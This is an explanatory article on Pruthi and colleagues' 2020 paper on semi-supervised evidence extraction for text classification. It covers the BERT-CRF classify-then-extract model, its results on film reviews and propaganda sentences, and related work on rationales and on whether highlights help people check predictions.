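# Weakly and semi-supervised evidence extraction by Danish Pruthi and colleagues

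## What counts as evidence for a prediction, and how it differs from an explanation

*Weakly- and Semi-supervised Evidence Extraction* is a 2020 paper on text classification by Danish Pruthi, Bhuwan Dhingra, Graham Neubig and Zachary Lipton of Carnegie Mellon University. It appeared in Findings of EMNLP, a companion volume to one of the main conferences on natural language processing. A text classifier assigns a label to a document, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review. The paper is about how to train a classifier that also marks the passages a reader needs to check the label, when people have marked such passages in only a few of the training documents. Pruthi was then a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon and is now an assistant professor at the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore, according to his profile on the website of Schmidt Sciences, a research funder.

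When a model gives only a label for a long document, the reader must either trust the label or read the whole document. Often a small part of the input is enough to confirm the label. A patch of a large photograph can confirm the label "hamster", and one sentence in a long clinical note may confirm a diagnosis. Pruthi and colleagues call such a part evidence. Researchers had been highlighting parts of inputs for years before 2020, but mostly to explain models' predictions, and their terms did not clearly distinguish explanations from evidence.

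### Rationales, explanations and evidence

A rationale is a span of text that a person or a model marks as the reason for a label. Zaidan and Eisner (2008), in *Modeling Annotators*, used the word for phrases that a human annotator highlights while classifying a film review. They report that highlighting only doubled the time per review, although annotators marked 5 to 11 phrases in each. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, used it for text that a model selects, which should be short and sufficient for reaching nearly the same prediction as the whole document. By 2020, then, "rationale" could mean a person's grounds for thinking a review negative or the words a network used to classify it as negative, which may be different words.

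A local explanation concerns only the model. It marks the features of the input that supposedly drove one prediction. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, a method for producing such explanations. For a text, LIME removes words at random, records the classifier's output on each altered copy, and fits a small linear model to the results, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. The words with the largest weights in the linear model are the explanation. It is "local" because the linear model has to agree with the classifier only on texts close to that document.

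In one of their examples, a classifier sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out data. LIME showed that it relied on words from message headers, such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. This is an excellent local explanation because it exposes a classifier that nobody should deploy, but the word "Posting" doesn't help a reader check whether a given message is about atheism.

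*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) argues for separating two standards by which people judge explanations. An explanation is faithful if it reflects what produced the model's prediction. It is plausible if it looks right to people, whether or not it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its prediction is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with this system because they would be more likely to trust the correct predictions, even though the highlights would give them no information about how the model decides.

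Pruthi and colleagues avoid much of this difficulty by using highlights as evidence rather than as explanations. By evidence they mean the part of an input that lets a person quickly verify that a predicted label is correct. Unlike an explanation, evidence in this sense involves no claim about the model, only one about the document.

The difference matters most for evaluation. An explanation describes how a particular model reached its prediction, so two classifiers that both call a review negative but rely on different words need different explanations. Nobody can write down the correct explanation in advance. As Jacovi and Goldberg put it, people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Researchers can only test explanations indirectly, for instance by deleting the highlighted words to see whether the prediction changes. Evidence depends on the task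 instead. A sentence that confirms a diagnosis does so whichever classifier proposed the diagnosis, so people can mark such sentences once and compare any model's marks with their own.

Evidence differs from plausibility, although human opinion sets the standard for both. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines plausibility as being convincing about the model's prediction, regardless of whether the model was correct. Evidence is supposed to help a reader find out whether the model was correct. If the label is wrong, even the best supporting passage should look weak, and a highlight that convinces the reader of the wrong label has failed.

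More recent work has a third standard that comes closer. In the Copenhagen doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) lists utility alongside faithfulness and plausibility. An explanation has utility if it helps users reach their goal, such as making a more accurate decision. The terms still overlap, though. Sun describes highlighted explanations as picking out "salient input evidence", while a user study in the same thesis examines evidence and explanations as separate aids for checking a model's verdicts.

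### The word "horror"

The paper illustrates the difference with the one-line review "A horror movie that lacks cohesion." In a standard collection of film reviews, the word "horror" predicts a negative verdict because, according to Pruthi and colleagues, horror films tend to get poorer ratings than other genres. If a classifier has learned this pattern, a faithful explanation of its prediction would have to include "horror". But no expert would mark the word as evidence, since a review can praise a horror film. "Lacks cohesion" is evidence because it is a complaint, from which a reader can agree that the review is negative.

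The example comes from an experiment by Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019). They sampled 2,500 reviews and asked crowd workers to rewrite each one to reverse its verdict, with no unnecessary changes. Linear classifiers gave large weights to "horror" as a sign of a negative review and "romantic" as a sign of a positive one, but the workers did not change either word. When Kaushik and colleagues trained on the originals and the rewrites together, such words appeared under both labels and stopped predicting either.

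In another test, they cut out the passages that workers had changed and trained five classifiers to predict the label from the remaining text, which would have suited either verdict. Three of the classifiers still got 58% to 60% of intact reviews right, where guessing gets about 50%. The other two stayed at about chance, including BERT, the 2018 pretrained language model on which Pruthi and colleagues build. The remaining text therefore carried a modest signal, but BERT did not learn to use it from about 1,700 training reviews.

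When a model is trained to select text using only documents and their labels, training rewards any selection that predicts the label. If "horror" and "lacks cohesion" predict it equally well, the model has no basis for choosing between them, and if "horror" predicts it better, training favours the wrong one. Pruthi and colleagues therefore call the task underspecified when nobody has marked any evidence, because many selections fit the labels and only some of them would help a reader. More labelled reviews from the same source would not fix this, because genre and rating are correlated in those reviews. They conclude that a model needs at least some documents in which people have marked the evidence to learn to extract it.

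The problem is more serious for some labels than others. Lei and colleagues, who used no human marks in training, deliberately chose tasks with little ambiguity. In one, the model had to find the words in a beer review that account for the rating of the beer's appearance, such as "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color". Few other words in a review bear on that rating so directly. But the ratings for different aspects of a beer had an average correlation of 63.5%, so praise for the smell also gives some information about the appearance rating.

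Human-marked evidence is less exact than the term "ground truth" implies. When two workers rewrote the same film review for Kaushik and colleagues, the positions they changed overlapped by only 25.5% on average, and by about 16% for the longest reviews. Rewriting is a different task from highlighting, but the low overlap suggests that people don't agree on a single part of a review that conveys its verdict. Zaidan and Eisner found it useful to model each annotator's highlighting habits separately.

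Evidence is defined as text that lets a person check a label quickly, but researchers score it by agreement with annotators' marks as a stand-in. A long negative review may contain six damning sentences, any one of which would let a reader check the label. A model that marks one of them has met the definition, but if the annotator marked the other five, the model is scored as wrong.

### Strong supervision, and two meanings of "weak"

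Pruthi and colleagues train on a few documents in which people have marked the evidence (strong supervision) and many that carry only a class label (weak supervision). The marked documents make up about 5% of the training material or less in their experiments, which is why the title includes "semi-supervised". If every document had marked evidence, this would be ordinary training on two tasks at once. Without any marked evidence, the model would again select words like "horror", which help predict the label but aren't evidence for it.

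In other work, "weak supervision" often means training with labels that a program produces automatically and that contain errors. Wang (2020), in *Knowledge Efficient Deep Learning for Natural Language Processing*, uses the term this way for both rules that generate noisy training examples from unlabelled text and constraints on how labels should fit together.

In *Evidence Sentence Extraction for Machine Reading Comprehension*, for example, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2019) wanted to find the sentences that support the answer to a multiple-choice question. In most such datasets, people haven't labelled these sentences, so the team generated labels automatically. Each word in the correct answer counts 1, each word that occurs only in the question counts 0.1, and all other words count 0. A program picks up to three or five sentences, depending on the dataset, whose distinct words add up to the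 highest total. The extractor learns from these "silver standard" sentences, helped by hand-written rules that correct some of the errors, such as the rule that neighbouring sentences tend to have the same label. The remaining noise did fairly little harm on one dataset, where a question-answering model scored 70.5 with sentences from this extractor, against 72.3 when the extractor had learned from human labels.

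The automatic labels of Wang and colleagues mark which sentences are evidence, but unreliably. The document labels that Pruthi and colleagues use may be perfectly accurate, but they give only the verdict. From here on, "weak supervision" means the use of document labels.

### The rationale systems behind the paper

Zaidan and Eisner used human highlights to improve a classifier, which is the reverse of the problem here. They jointly fitted a classifier of reviews and a model of how an annotator who knows which words matter chooses what to highlight, so the highlights helped the classifier learn which words to weight. After training, they used only the classifier, because new documents have no highlights. Pruthi and colleagues split the likelihood in the same way, but their main goal is to predict the highlights.

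Lei and colleagues started from labels alone and trained two networks together. A generator assigns each word a probability of selection and draws a selection from those probabilities. An encoder then predicts the label from the selected words. Write z for the selection, with zₜ equal to 1 if the generator keeps word t and 0 if it drops it. The training cost is the prediction error plus

λ₁‖z‖ + λ₂ Σₜ |zₜ − zₜ₋₁|

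The first term penalises every word kept. The second penalises each start or stop in the selection, which favours phrases over scattered words. The two λs set the weight of each penalty. Because each word is either kept or dropped entirely, the usual gradient calculation does not work, so Lei and colleagues estimated the gradient from sampled selections. Later researchers found this kind of training unstable.

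In *An Information Bottleneck Approach for Controlling Conciseness in Rationale Extraction*, Paranjape, Joshi and colleagues (2020) kept the joint design but selected whole sentences. An information bottleneck is a compressed version of an input that keeps as little information as possible about the input and as much as possible about the label. Training minimises I(X, Z) − βI(Z, Y), where X is the document, Z the selected text, Y the label, I the mutual information between two quantities, and β the weight on keeping what predicts the label. In practice, the researcher sets a target share of sentences, say a tenth if people typically mark a tenth of the text, and training penalises selection probabilities that differ from it. Paranjape and colleagues also built a semi-supervised version, in which human marks on about a quarter of the training documents replace that penalty.

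In *Inferring Which Medical Treatments Work from Reports of Clinical Trials*, Lehman, Barzilay and colleagues (2019) used articles of about 4,200 words to determine whether a treatment had significantly raised, significantly lowered or not significantly changed an outcome relative to an alternative. Pruthi and colleagues compare with a pipeline from that paper, in which one model learns from doctors' marks to find the evidence and a second, independent model answers from that evidence alone. Lehman and colleagues also tried training the two steps jointly.

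The way Lehman and colleagues built their dataset shows how evidence is used. Some doctors wrote answers and marked the snippets that supported them, and other doctors checked both. Lehman and colleagues call the checking relatively easy, because the checker already has the relevant information. The checkers rejected 6.7% of the answers and 7.1% of the snippets.

Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, trained separate stages without human-marked evidence. They first train an ordinary classifier on whole documents and use it only to score tokens, the words or pieces of words that the model reads. One possible score is attention, the weights with which a network combines information from different tokens. They keep the highest-scoring tokens, or the highest-scoring unbroken span, and train a new classifier on that text alone. The scores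 need not be faithful to the first classifier. Jain and colleagues call the result faithful by construction because the second classifier sees only the selected text, but this does not explain why those tokens were selected.

The classifier in Zhong, Shao and McKeown (2019), *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention*, takes a whole sentence and predicts how one party in it feels about another. In "I respect my collaborator", the human-marked word is "respect". Training penalizes the model when its attention departs from an even spread over the marked words. Zhong and colleagues caution that attention which matches human marks is plausible but may still be unfaithful, so they tested the two properties separately. They also tried marking only some of the training sentences, and found that a small number of marks gave half the improvement in classification.

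## How the model classifies a document and then marks the evidence

Pruthi and colleagues' classifier reads the whole document and predicts a label, and a second component then marks the evidence for that label. Most earlier systems work in the opposite order, selecting text first and predicting the label from the selection. The main advantage of classifying first is that a document with a label but no marked evidence can train the classifier directly, without any guess about what its evidence would have been.

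### Two ways to factorise the likelihood

Suppose there are n training documents. Document i is a sequence of tokens xᵢ with a class label yᵢ. For m of the documents, where m is much smaller than n, people have also marked the evidence. A binary vector eᵢ records the marks, with eᵢⱼ equal to 1 if token j is part of the evidence and 0 otherwise. The aim is to model p(y, e | x), the joint probability of the label and the marks given the document.

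The rules of probability allow two ways of splitting this into steps:

p(y, e | x) = p(e | x) p(y | x, e)

p(y, e | x) = p(y | x) p(e | x, y)

Both lines are exact. Systems that extract evidence before classifying use the upper line but replace p(y | x, e) with p(y | e), so the classifier receives only the marked text. They assume that the label depends on the document only through the evidence. This is a strong assumption for film reviews. A reviewer may call the first ten minutes dull and then praise the rest of the film, and a classifier that receives only "dull" will misclassify the review.

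The lower line is classify, then extract. It needs no such assumption, because the classifier p(y | x) reads everything.

### Learning from documents without marks

For n − m of the documents, nobody has marked the evidence, so e is unknown. To find the probability of the label alone, one has to add up the probabilities of all the ways in which the evidence could have been marked. For classify, then extract, this is easy:

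Σₑ p(y | x) p(e | x, y) = p(y | x) Σₑ p(e | x, y) = p(y | x)

The probabilities of all possible markings sum to one, so the extraction factor disappears and leaves an ordinary classifier. For extract, then classify, the sum is

Σₑ p(e | x) p(y | e)

and nothing cancels, because p(y | e) changes with each selection. A document of T tokens has 2ᵀ possible selections, which for 600 tokens is about 4 × 10¹⁸⁰.

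Extract-first systems can still learn from unmarked documents, but they have to work around this sum. Lei and colleagues did so by sampling selections. *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables* (Bastings, Aziz and Titov, 2019) replaced the on-off choice for each word with a random variable that is often exactly 0 or 1 but can also fall in between, which allows ordinary gradient training. The restriction to m documents that Pruthi and colleagues point out applies to supervised pipelines, in which both steps train on human-marked evidence.

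Another risk of learning to select text from labels alone is that the selector can encode the label in its choice of text. *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) describes a selector that picks a single comma for one class and a single full stop for the other. The classifier then predicts the label perfectly from a punctuation mark that is uninformative to a reader. This cannot happen in classify, then extract, because the label of a document without marked evidence does not reward any particular selection.

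If the marked documents come first in the numbering, the training objective, to be maximised, is

Σᵢ₌₁ⁿ log p_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ) + Σᵢ₌₁ᵐ log p_φ(eᵢ | xᵢ, yᵢ; θ)

There are n classification terms and m extraction terms. The classifier's parameters are θ, and the extractor's own weights are φ. The extraction terms also contain θ because the extractor takes its features from the classifier.

The two sums can differ greatly in size. Zaidan and Eisner, whose likelihood has the same form, had about 74,000 word tags but only 100 class labels for 100 documents. With equal weights, training improved the predicted highlights but noticeably lowered classification accuracy. They therefore multiplied the highlighting sum by a constant, typically between 1/300 and 1/50. Pruthi and colleagues train both parts together but do not report any weighting between them.

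### The classifier and the tagger

The classifier is BERT. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) pretrained it on unlabelled text to represent each token by a vector that depends on the words to its left and right. BERT needs only one additional output layer to learn a new task. It places a classification token, CLS, in front of the text. The output layer turns this token's final vector into class probabilities, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes.

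The extractor is a linear-chain conditional random field (CRF), a model that scores a whole sequence of tags at once. Here each token gets the tag 1 (evidence) or 0 (not evidence), and the probability of a sequence of tags is

p_φ(e | x, y) = (1 / Z(x, y)) exp{ Σₜ Σₖ φₖ fₖ(eₜ, eₜ₋₁, xₜ, y) }

The index t runs over positions in the document and k over features. Each feature fₖ has a learned weight φₖ. Pruthi and colleagues leave the sum over t implicit in their formula. The standard definition in *An Introduction to Conditional Random Fields* (2010) uses a product of exponentials over positions, which is equivalent to summing over t inside the exponential.

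Z(x, y) makes the probabilities sum to one. It is a sum over all 2ᵀ tag sequences, but a program can compute it in one pass through the document because each feature involves at most two neighbouring tags. The program keeps one running total for sequences that end in 0 and another for those that end in 1. The sum in the extract-then-classify approach has no such shortcut when the classifier is a neural network that reads the whole selection together.

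Emission features connect a token with its own tag. Pruthi and colleagues try two kinds:

- BERT's final vector for the token, which reflects its context in the document.
- The attention from the CLS token to that token in BERT's last layer, with one value for each attention head (one of several sets of attention weights that the layer computes in parallel).

The attention values measure how much weight the CLS token gives each word in that layer. The token vectors contain more information, including some that the classifier may not use.

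Transition features connect a tag with the one before it. The four possible transitions are starting a span, continuing it, ending it and staying outside. If the weights for continuing and staying outside are high, the model favours a few unbroken spans over scattered words. The CRF learns these weights from the marked documents, whereas Lei and colleagues chose the strength of their penalty on broken selections. The system for detecting moral values in text presented in *Less Is Moral* (2026) instead uses a selector that gives each token a separate probability of being in a human-marked span, and training adds a penalty when neighbouring probabilities differ.

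Pruthi and colleagues did not test their extractor without the CRF, so it is unclear how much the transition weights add to BERT's vectors, which already contain information about neighbouring words. *Portuguese Named Entity Recognition using BERT-CRF* (Souza, Nogueira and Lotufo, 2019) tested BERT with a CRF on finding names, dates and similar items in Portuguese text. With ten types of item, adding the CRF raised the F1 score of a multilingual BERT from 73.4 to 74.2, but lowered that of a Portuguese BERT of the same size from 78.0 to 77.7. Evidence spans are often longer than names, so contiguity may matter more for them.

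Classification and evidence extraction share one copy of BERT, and training on either task updates it. The thousands of documents with only a label therefore help the extractor indirectly, by improving the vectors it uses. The documents with marked evidence also affect the classifier. Updating BERT improved results in Souza and colleagues' Portuguese experiments. F1 was 75.7 with a CRF when they froze the model and trained only the layers above it, and 77.7 when they trained everything.

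After training, the classifier chooses a label, and the CRF then finds the most probable evidence tags given that label. The tags cannot change the label. Similarly, when a large language model writes a label and then a rationale, the rationale cannot change the label. *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding* (2025) leaves this order out of its accuracy comparison because the model writes the label first, as it does when it writes no rationale.

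### Separate weights for each label

The factor p(e | x, y) allows the evidence to depend on the label, but a CRF uses the label only if its features include it. Pruthi and colleagues test some versions without the label in the features, and these mark the same evidence whether the classifier predicts "positive" or "negative".

To condition on the label, Pruthi and colleagues make two copies of every emission feature, one active only when y is "negative" and the other only when y is "positive". Each class has its own emission weights, but the classes share the transition weights. The model uses the emission weights for the true label in training and for the predicted label at test time. The word "brilliant" can then raise the chance of a mark in a positive review and lower it in a negative one. The same construction works for more than two classes.

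An invented example shows how the parts combine. Take the phrase "unfunny and dull". Under "negative", tagging the three words as evidence scores 2, −0.5 and 2. Under "positive", the scores are −1.5, −0.5 and −1.5. Leaving a word untagged scores 0, and each pair of equal neighbouring tags adds 1. There are eight ways to mark the phrase:

| Words marked | Score, "negative" | Probability | Score, "positive" | Probability |
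|---|---|---|---|---|
| unfunny and dull | 5.5 | 0.66 | −1.5 | 0.02 |
| unfunny, dull | 4 | 0.15 | −3 | 0.005 |
| unfunny | 3 | 0.05 | −0.5 | 0.06 |
| dull | 3 | 0.05 | −0.5 | 0.06 |
| unfunny and | 2.5 | 0.03 | −1 | 0.04 |
| and dull | 2.5 | 0.03 | −1 | 0.04 |
| none | 2 | 0.02 | 2 | 0.72 |
| and | −0.5 | 0.002 | −0.5 | 0.06 |

The probability of a marking is the exponential of its score divided by the sum of all eight exponentials for that label. Under "negative", marking the whole phrase scores highest, at 5.5, with 2 − 0.5 + 2 = 3.5 from the words and 2 from the two matching pairs. Marking only the adjectives scores 4, because neither pair matches. Without the neighbour bonus, the adjectives would score higher than the whole phrase, 4 to 3.5. The word "and" is poor evidence by itself, but the CRF includes it because it joins two words that are good evidence.

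Under "positive", marking nothing has the highest score, 2, all from matching pairs. Its probability is 0.72, higher than the 0.66 for the best marking under "negative", although the phrase is plainly negative. The probabilities sum to one separately for each label, so they can be used to compare markings for a given label but not to choose the label, which the classifier does.

### Two sides of the same review

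Since the label is an input to the extractor, a user can request evidence for a label the classifier did not predict. Pruthi and colleagues suggest doing this when a document has features of several classes or the classifier's prediction is uncertain. They illustrate it with extracts from two film reviews, which they say were not cherry-picked.

In one movie review, the writer reports that newspaper critics found the film "unfunny and dreadfully boring", disagrees with them and recommends it. The model marks the critics' complaint as evidence for "negative", and marks "an enjoyable movie and a good time" as evidence for "positive", along with the word "one" from "this is one to see". The spans suit their labels, but the reviewer rejects the critics' complaint, so someone who read only that span would wrongly confirm a negative verdict.

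The other review is about a thriller. The "negative" spans include "Most are unnecessarily complicated", which refers to escapist thrillers in general. The "positive" span praises the clever script and good direction of *The Fugitive*, which the writer cites as perhaps the best example of the genre. The model found critical and admiring language but did not separate judgements of the film under review from judgements of other films.

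The training data may make this harder. The annotators marked only passages that supported a review's actual verdict, so the "positive" weights are trained only on positive reviews. When a user asks for positive evidence in a negative review, the extractor has had no marked examples of that task. Chang and colleagues had earlier trained a system for this case without any marked evidence. For each class, one generator selects text from documents of that class and another selects text from documents of the other class. Both are trained to make a third network, the discriminator, classify their selection as coming from a document of the class. For a negative review, the "positive" generator therefore has to find the passages that most resemble the praise in positive reviews. This trains it to support the wrong label, but the training rewards resemblance to the class, so the generator could also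 succeed by selecting praise for a different film.

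## How well the model finds evidence, and whether marked text helps people check predictions

Pruthi and colleagues tested their model on film reviews and on propaganda in news articles. On both tasks, the evidence it marked matched human marks more closely than the evidence marked by the earlier methods they tried. Most of its improvement over the best method trained without human marks came from training on such marks. The researchers did not test whether the marks help people check predictions. Later user studies found that some kinds of highlighting help people decide and others make their decisions worse.

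### The two tasks

The film reviews come from IMDb, and each is labelled "positive" or "negative". The training set has 25,000 reviews, and another 25,000, about different films, are for development and testing. The evidence marks come from a further 1,800 reviews that Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko collected in 2007. Of these, 1,200 are for training, 300 for development and 300 for testing. The reviews average more than 600 words, so good evidence could save a reader a lot of time.

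In the propaganda task, each input is a sentence from a news article, labeled as containing propaganda or not. Experts had marked the words that carry a propaganda technique, such as an appeal to authority. Sentences without propaganda have no marks. There are 10,800 training sentences, 1,700 for development and 4,000 for testing. Pruthi and colleagues used the marks for only 5% of the training sentences, about 540. The task is a reasonable test of extraction but a weaker test of whether marked text helps people, because reading one sentence takes hardly longer than reading the marked part of it.

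Token-level F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, measures how well the model finds evidence. Precision is the share of the model's marked tokens that the annotators also marked, and recall is the share of the annotators' marked tokens that the model found. Each score below is the average of five training runs.

| Method | Learns from human marks | Sentiment F1 | Propaganda F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
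| Pipeline | yes | 14.0 | – |
| Information bottleneck | no | 12.3 | – |
| Information bottleneck, semi-supervised | yes | 18.1 | – |
| Top attention | no | 27.7 | 27.4 |
| Supervised attention | yes | 43.1 | 34.2 |
| Extraction alone (BERT and CRF) | yes | 42.6 | 39.1 |
| Joint model, attention features | yes | 45.2 | 41.0 |
| Joint model, BERT's token vectors | yes | 45.4 | 41.5 |
| The same, with the predicted label | yes | 46.3 | 41.2 |
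| The same, with the true label | yes | 46.8 | 45.0 |

The last row is an upper bound because a deployed system does not know the true label. The pipeline and the information bottleneck select whole sentences, so they cannot be used on the propaganda task, where each input is a single sentence.

An F1 of 46 is not high. If precision and recall were equal, more than half of the tokens the model marks would be ones the annotators did not mark. Some of these may be good evidence that the annotators missed. Pruthi and colleagues do not report how well two people agree when marking the same reviews, so it is hard to tell how much better a model could do.

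### Where the gain comes from

Top attention marks the tokens to which BERT's classification token gives the most weight. It uses human marks only to set the share of tokens to select. Extraction alone trains BERT and the CRF on the marked documents, without using the other labels. It scores 14.9 points higher than top attention on sentiment and 11.7 points higher on propaganda.

These differences are not entirely due to the marks, because the two methods also select text differently. Supervised attention is a closer comparison because it still uses attention to select tokens but trains it to match the human marks. This training adds 15.4 points on sentiment and 6.8 on propaganda, so a good part of the 11.7-point difference on propaganda may come from the more flexible extractor.

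Joint training adds another 2.8 points on sentiment and 2.4 on propaganda. These modest gains support the paper's central idea, that documents with only a class label can help a model find evidence. The choice of features matters even less. BERT's full token vectors beat its attention values by only 0.2 and 0.5 points.

Learning to mark evidence did little to improve classification. Accuracy on sentiment was 93.1% for BERT alone and 93.3% for the joint model. On propaganda, the classification F1 fell from 65.8 to 64.1.

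Conditioning on the predicted label adds 0.9 points on sentiment, but Pruthi and colleagues report no measure of spread for the scores in the table, so a difference this small may not be reliable. Conditioning lowers the score on propaganda by 0.3 points. They attribute the drop to misclassified sentences. The classifier's F1 is only about 65, so the extractor often receives the wrong label.

Classifier errors also do more harm on this task. Sentences without propaganda never have marks, so the extractor learns to mark nothing under that label. It will therefore tend to miss the evidence when the classifier misses propaganda. If the classifier wrongly predicts propaganda, the extractor will search for evidence where the annotators marked none.

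Given the true label, the model scores 45.0 on propaganda, 3.5 points above the joint model without labels. Part of this gain comes because the true label shows which texts contain anything to mark, information a real extractor would not have. On sentiment, where reviews of both classes contain evidence, the true label adds only 0.5 points over the predicted label.

### How many marked documents it takes

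Pruthi and colleagues also trained the models with fewer marked documents. On sentiment, supervised attention did best with fewer than 100 marked reviews. They explain that it has no new parameters to train, whereas the CRF must learn its weights from the marked reviews. Above 100, the joint model did better. On propaganda, their own models did best. The advantage of joint training over extraction alone shrank with more marked documents, as one would expect if class labels partly make up for missing marks.

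Marking a hundred reviews takes little time. If highlighting doubles the time per review, as Zaidan and Eisner found, marking 100 takes about as long as labelling 200 without marks. By the same estimate, all 1,200 marked training reviews take as long as 2,400 labels, about a tenth of the time needed to label the 25,000 labelled reviews.

### How fair the comparisons are

The table understates how well the sentence-level methods work, because it scores their selections word by word. Suppose an annotator marks 5 words in each of several 20-word sentences, and a method selects exactly those sentences. Its recall is 100% and its precision is 25%, so its F1 is 40, below the joint model's score, even though it chose the right sentences. Pruthi and colleagues acknowledge that selecting sentences but scoring words helps explain the low scores. They kept the information bottleneck at sentence level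 because, when it selects single tokens, it can encode the label in punctuation, like the selector that Chang and colleagues describe.

The pipeline is also at a disadvantage because it learns only from the 1,200 marked reviews, while the joint model also uses the other 25,000. Its classification accuracy is 76.9%, against about 93% for the joint model and the two attention methods. This counts fairly in favour of classifying first, since that design is meant to use the labels on those extra reviews. But the pipeline's 14.0 therefore reflects a shortage of data as well as a weaker extractor.

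Supervised attention and extraction alone are the more informative comparisons because they also mark tokens and learn from the same marked evidence. When the joint model uses the predicted label, it beats supervised attention by 3.2 points and extraction alone by 3.7 points on sentiment. On propaganda, it leads them by 7.0 and 2.1 points, respectively.

### Later methods that need few marks

In *Self-training with Few-shot Rationalization*, Bhat, Sordoni and Mukherjee (2021) objected that such methods still need thousands of class labels. Their method starts from 100 documents per class with both labels and marks, and treats the rest of the training set as unlabelled. A model trained on the small set predicts labels and marks for the other documents. A second model learns from those predictions, with more weight on the confident ones, then replaces the first, and the cycle repeats. Extra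 terms in the training objective favour selections that are short, unbroken and sufficient for the prediction, and whose removal leaves the model uncertain.

On film reviews, self-training raised the token F1 from 18 to 21 with 100 marked reviews per class, and from 26 to 31 with a quarter of the training data. A model trained on all of the roughly 1,600 marked reviews reached 41. The gain of 3 to 5 points from unlabelled text is similar to what Pruthi and colleagues got from labelled text. But on the clinical-trial articles of Lehman and colleagues, with 100 marked examples per class, self-training lowered the F1 from 30 to 19. On most datasets, the marks also began to drift after about ten cycles, as errors in the predicted marks built up.

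Scores from different papers are not directly comparable, even when the papers all use film reviews. Bhat and colleagues list a token F1 of 28 for the semi-supervised information bottleneck, while Pruthi and colleagues measured 18.1. The two papers split the reviews differently.

In *REFER*, Ghasemi Madani and Minervini (2023) trained a classifier and an extractor together, so that prediction errors are also used to adjust which words the extractor selects. In one of their datasets, the model has to decide whether the first sentence of a pair implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. On this task, human highlights raised the token F1 from 0.25 to 0.79, while accuracy stayed at about 90%. The model also did fairly well on 50 pairs that the researchers took from a different dataset and marked themselves, with an F1 of 0.62.

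Ghasemi Madani and Minervini then varied the share of training examples with human highlights. The model's agreement with human highlights stayed flat from 0.1% to 10% and reached the level of full annotation at 50%. They describe this as minimal supervision, but 50% is ten times the share that Pruthi and colleagues used.

### Language models that quote their evidence

A large language model can quote supporting passages when asked, without training on marked documents. In some tests, its quotations match human marks about as well as one person's marks match another's, but the tests are small and the measures differ.

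Jarolím, Fajčík and Makaiová (2025), in *Can LLMs extract human-like fine-grained evidence for evidence-based fact-checking?*, collected 186 Czech and Slovak claims, each with a relevant text. For each claim, two people independently marked the smallest part of the text that supports it. Their marks agreed with an F1 of 48. The two best language models scored 55 and 56 against one of the two sets of marks. They had 32 billion and 14 billion parameters, and a model with 685 billion did no better.

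These scores overstate the models' performance in two ways. The scoring ignores common words and pairs each quoted passage with its best match, so a model loses no points for marking fewer passages than the annotator. It also leaves out invalid answers, which were common because the models often failed to copy the text word for word. The worst model gave invalid answers for 61.8% of the claims. A CRF cannot make this error, since it only tags words already in the document.

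Agreement is higher on short film-review sentences. *LIME-LLM* (2026) reports an F1 of 0.66 for a prompted language model, with precision of 0.58 and recall of 0.77, but the test had only 30 examples, which the researchers also used to develop the prompt. *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification* (Brandl and Eberle, 2024) measures agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance. Four open models mostly scored between 0.4 and 0.6 on English film-review sentences, which average about 18 tokens. Brandl and Eberle found that agreement depends heavily on the length of the text and the difficulty of the task, so these results may not carry over to 600-word reviews. People also disagree with each other on hard material, and three annotators who marked evidence about climate claims had an average kappa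 of only 0.36.

Evidence of propaganda has proved harder to find. In *LLMs as Span Annotators*, Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) tested six language models on three marking tasks, one of which used articles from the propaganda corpus that Pruthi and colleagues used. Overall, the models agreed only moderately with human annotators, although they made errors about as often as skilled crowdworkers. *Are Large Language Models Good at Detecting Propaganda?* (2025) found that none of the models it tested, including GPT-4, beat a 2020 system that combines a CRF with RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT. Most of the models in these studies date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

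### Whether highlights help people

To test whether the marked text lets readers verify labels quickly, Pruthi and colleagues would have had to show people predictions with and without it, and record how long they took and how many errors they caught.

Pruthi later worked on a roughly similar experiment, reported in *Assisting Human Decisions in Document Matching* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2023). The researchers asked 271 people to pick which of three news articles a summary described. Each person answered 16 questions, with up to three minutes per question, and saw a model's similarity score for every article. One group saw only the scores, and four other groups also saw different kinds of highlights. In the 12 hard questions, the three articles shared a topic and differed in small details.

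| Highlights | Accuracy on hard questions | Seconds per hard question |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.6% | 41.7 |
| Words that influenced the similarity score (SHAP) | 35.2% | less than with none |
| Key sentences from a summarisation model (BERTSum) | 36.7% | 48.9 |
| Sentences closest in meaning to those of the summary | 58.6% | 32.9 |

SHAP produces a local explanation, and its highlights made people less accurate than they were with no highlights. The task-specific highlights in the last row are closer to evidence, because they mark the details a person needs to compare. In one question about a volcanic eruption in Chile, only the correct article mentioned rising rivers. The task-specific highlights made that detail stand out, but the SHAP and BERTSum highlights did not.

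Most participants in every group thought that their highlights had helped, including those whose accuracy had dropped, so asking users whether they like the evidence is a poor substitute for measuring their decisions. The experiment supports choosing highlights to suit the reader's task, but its best highlights came from a similarity measure, not from a model trained on human marks.

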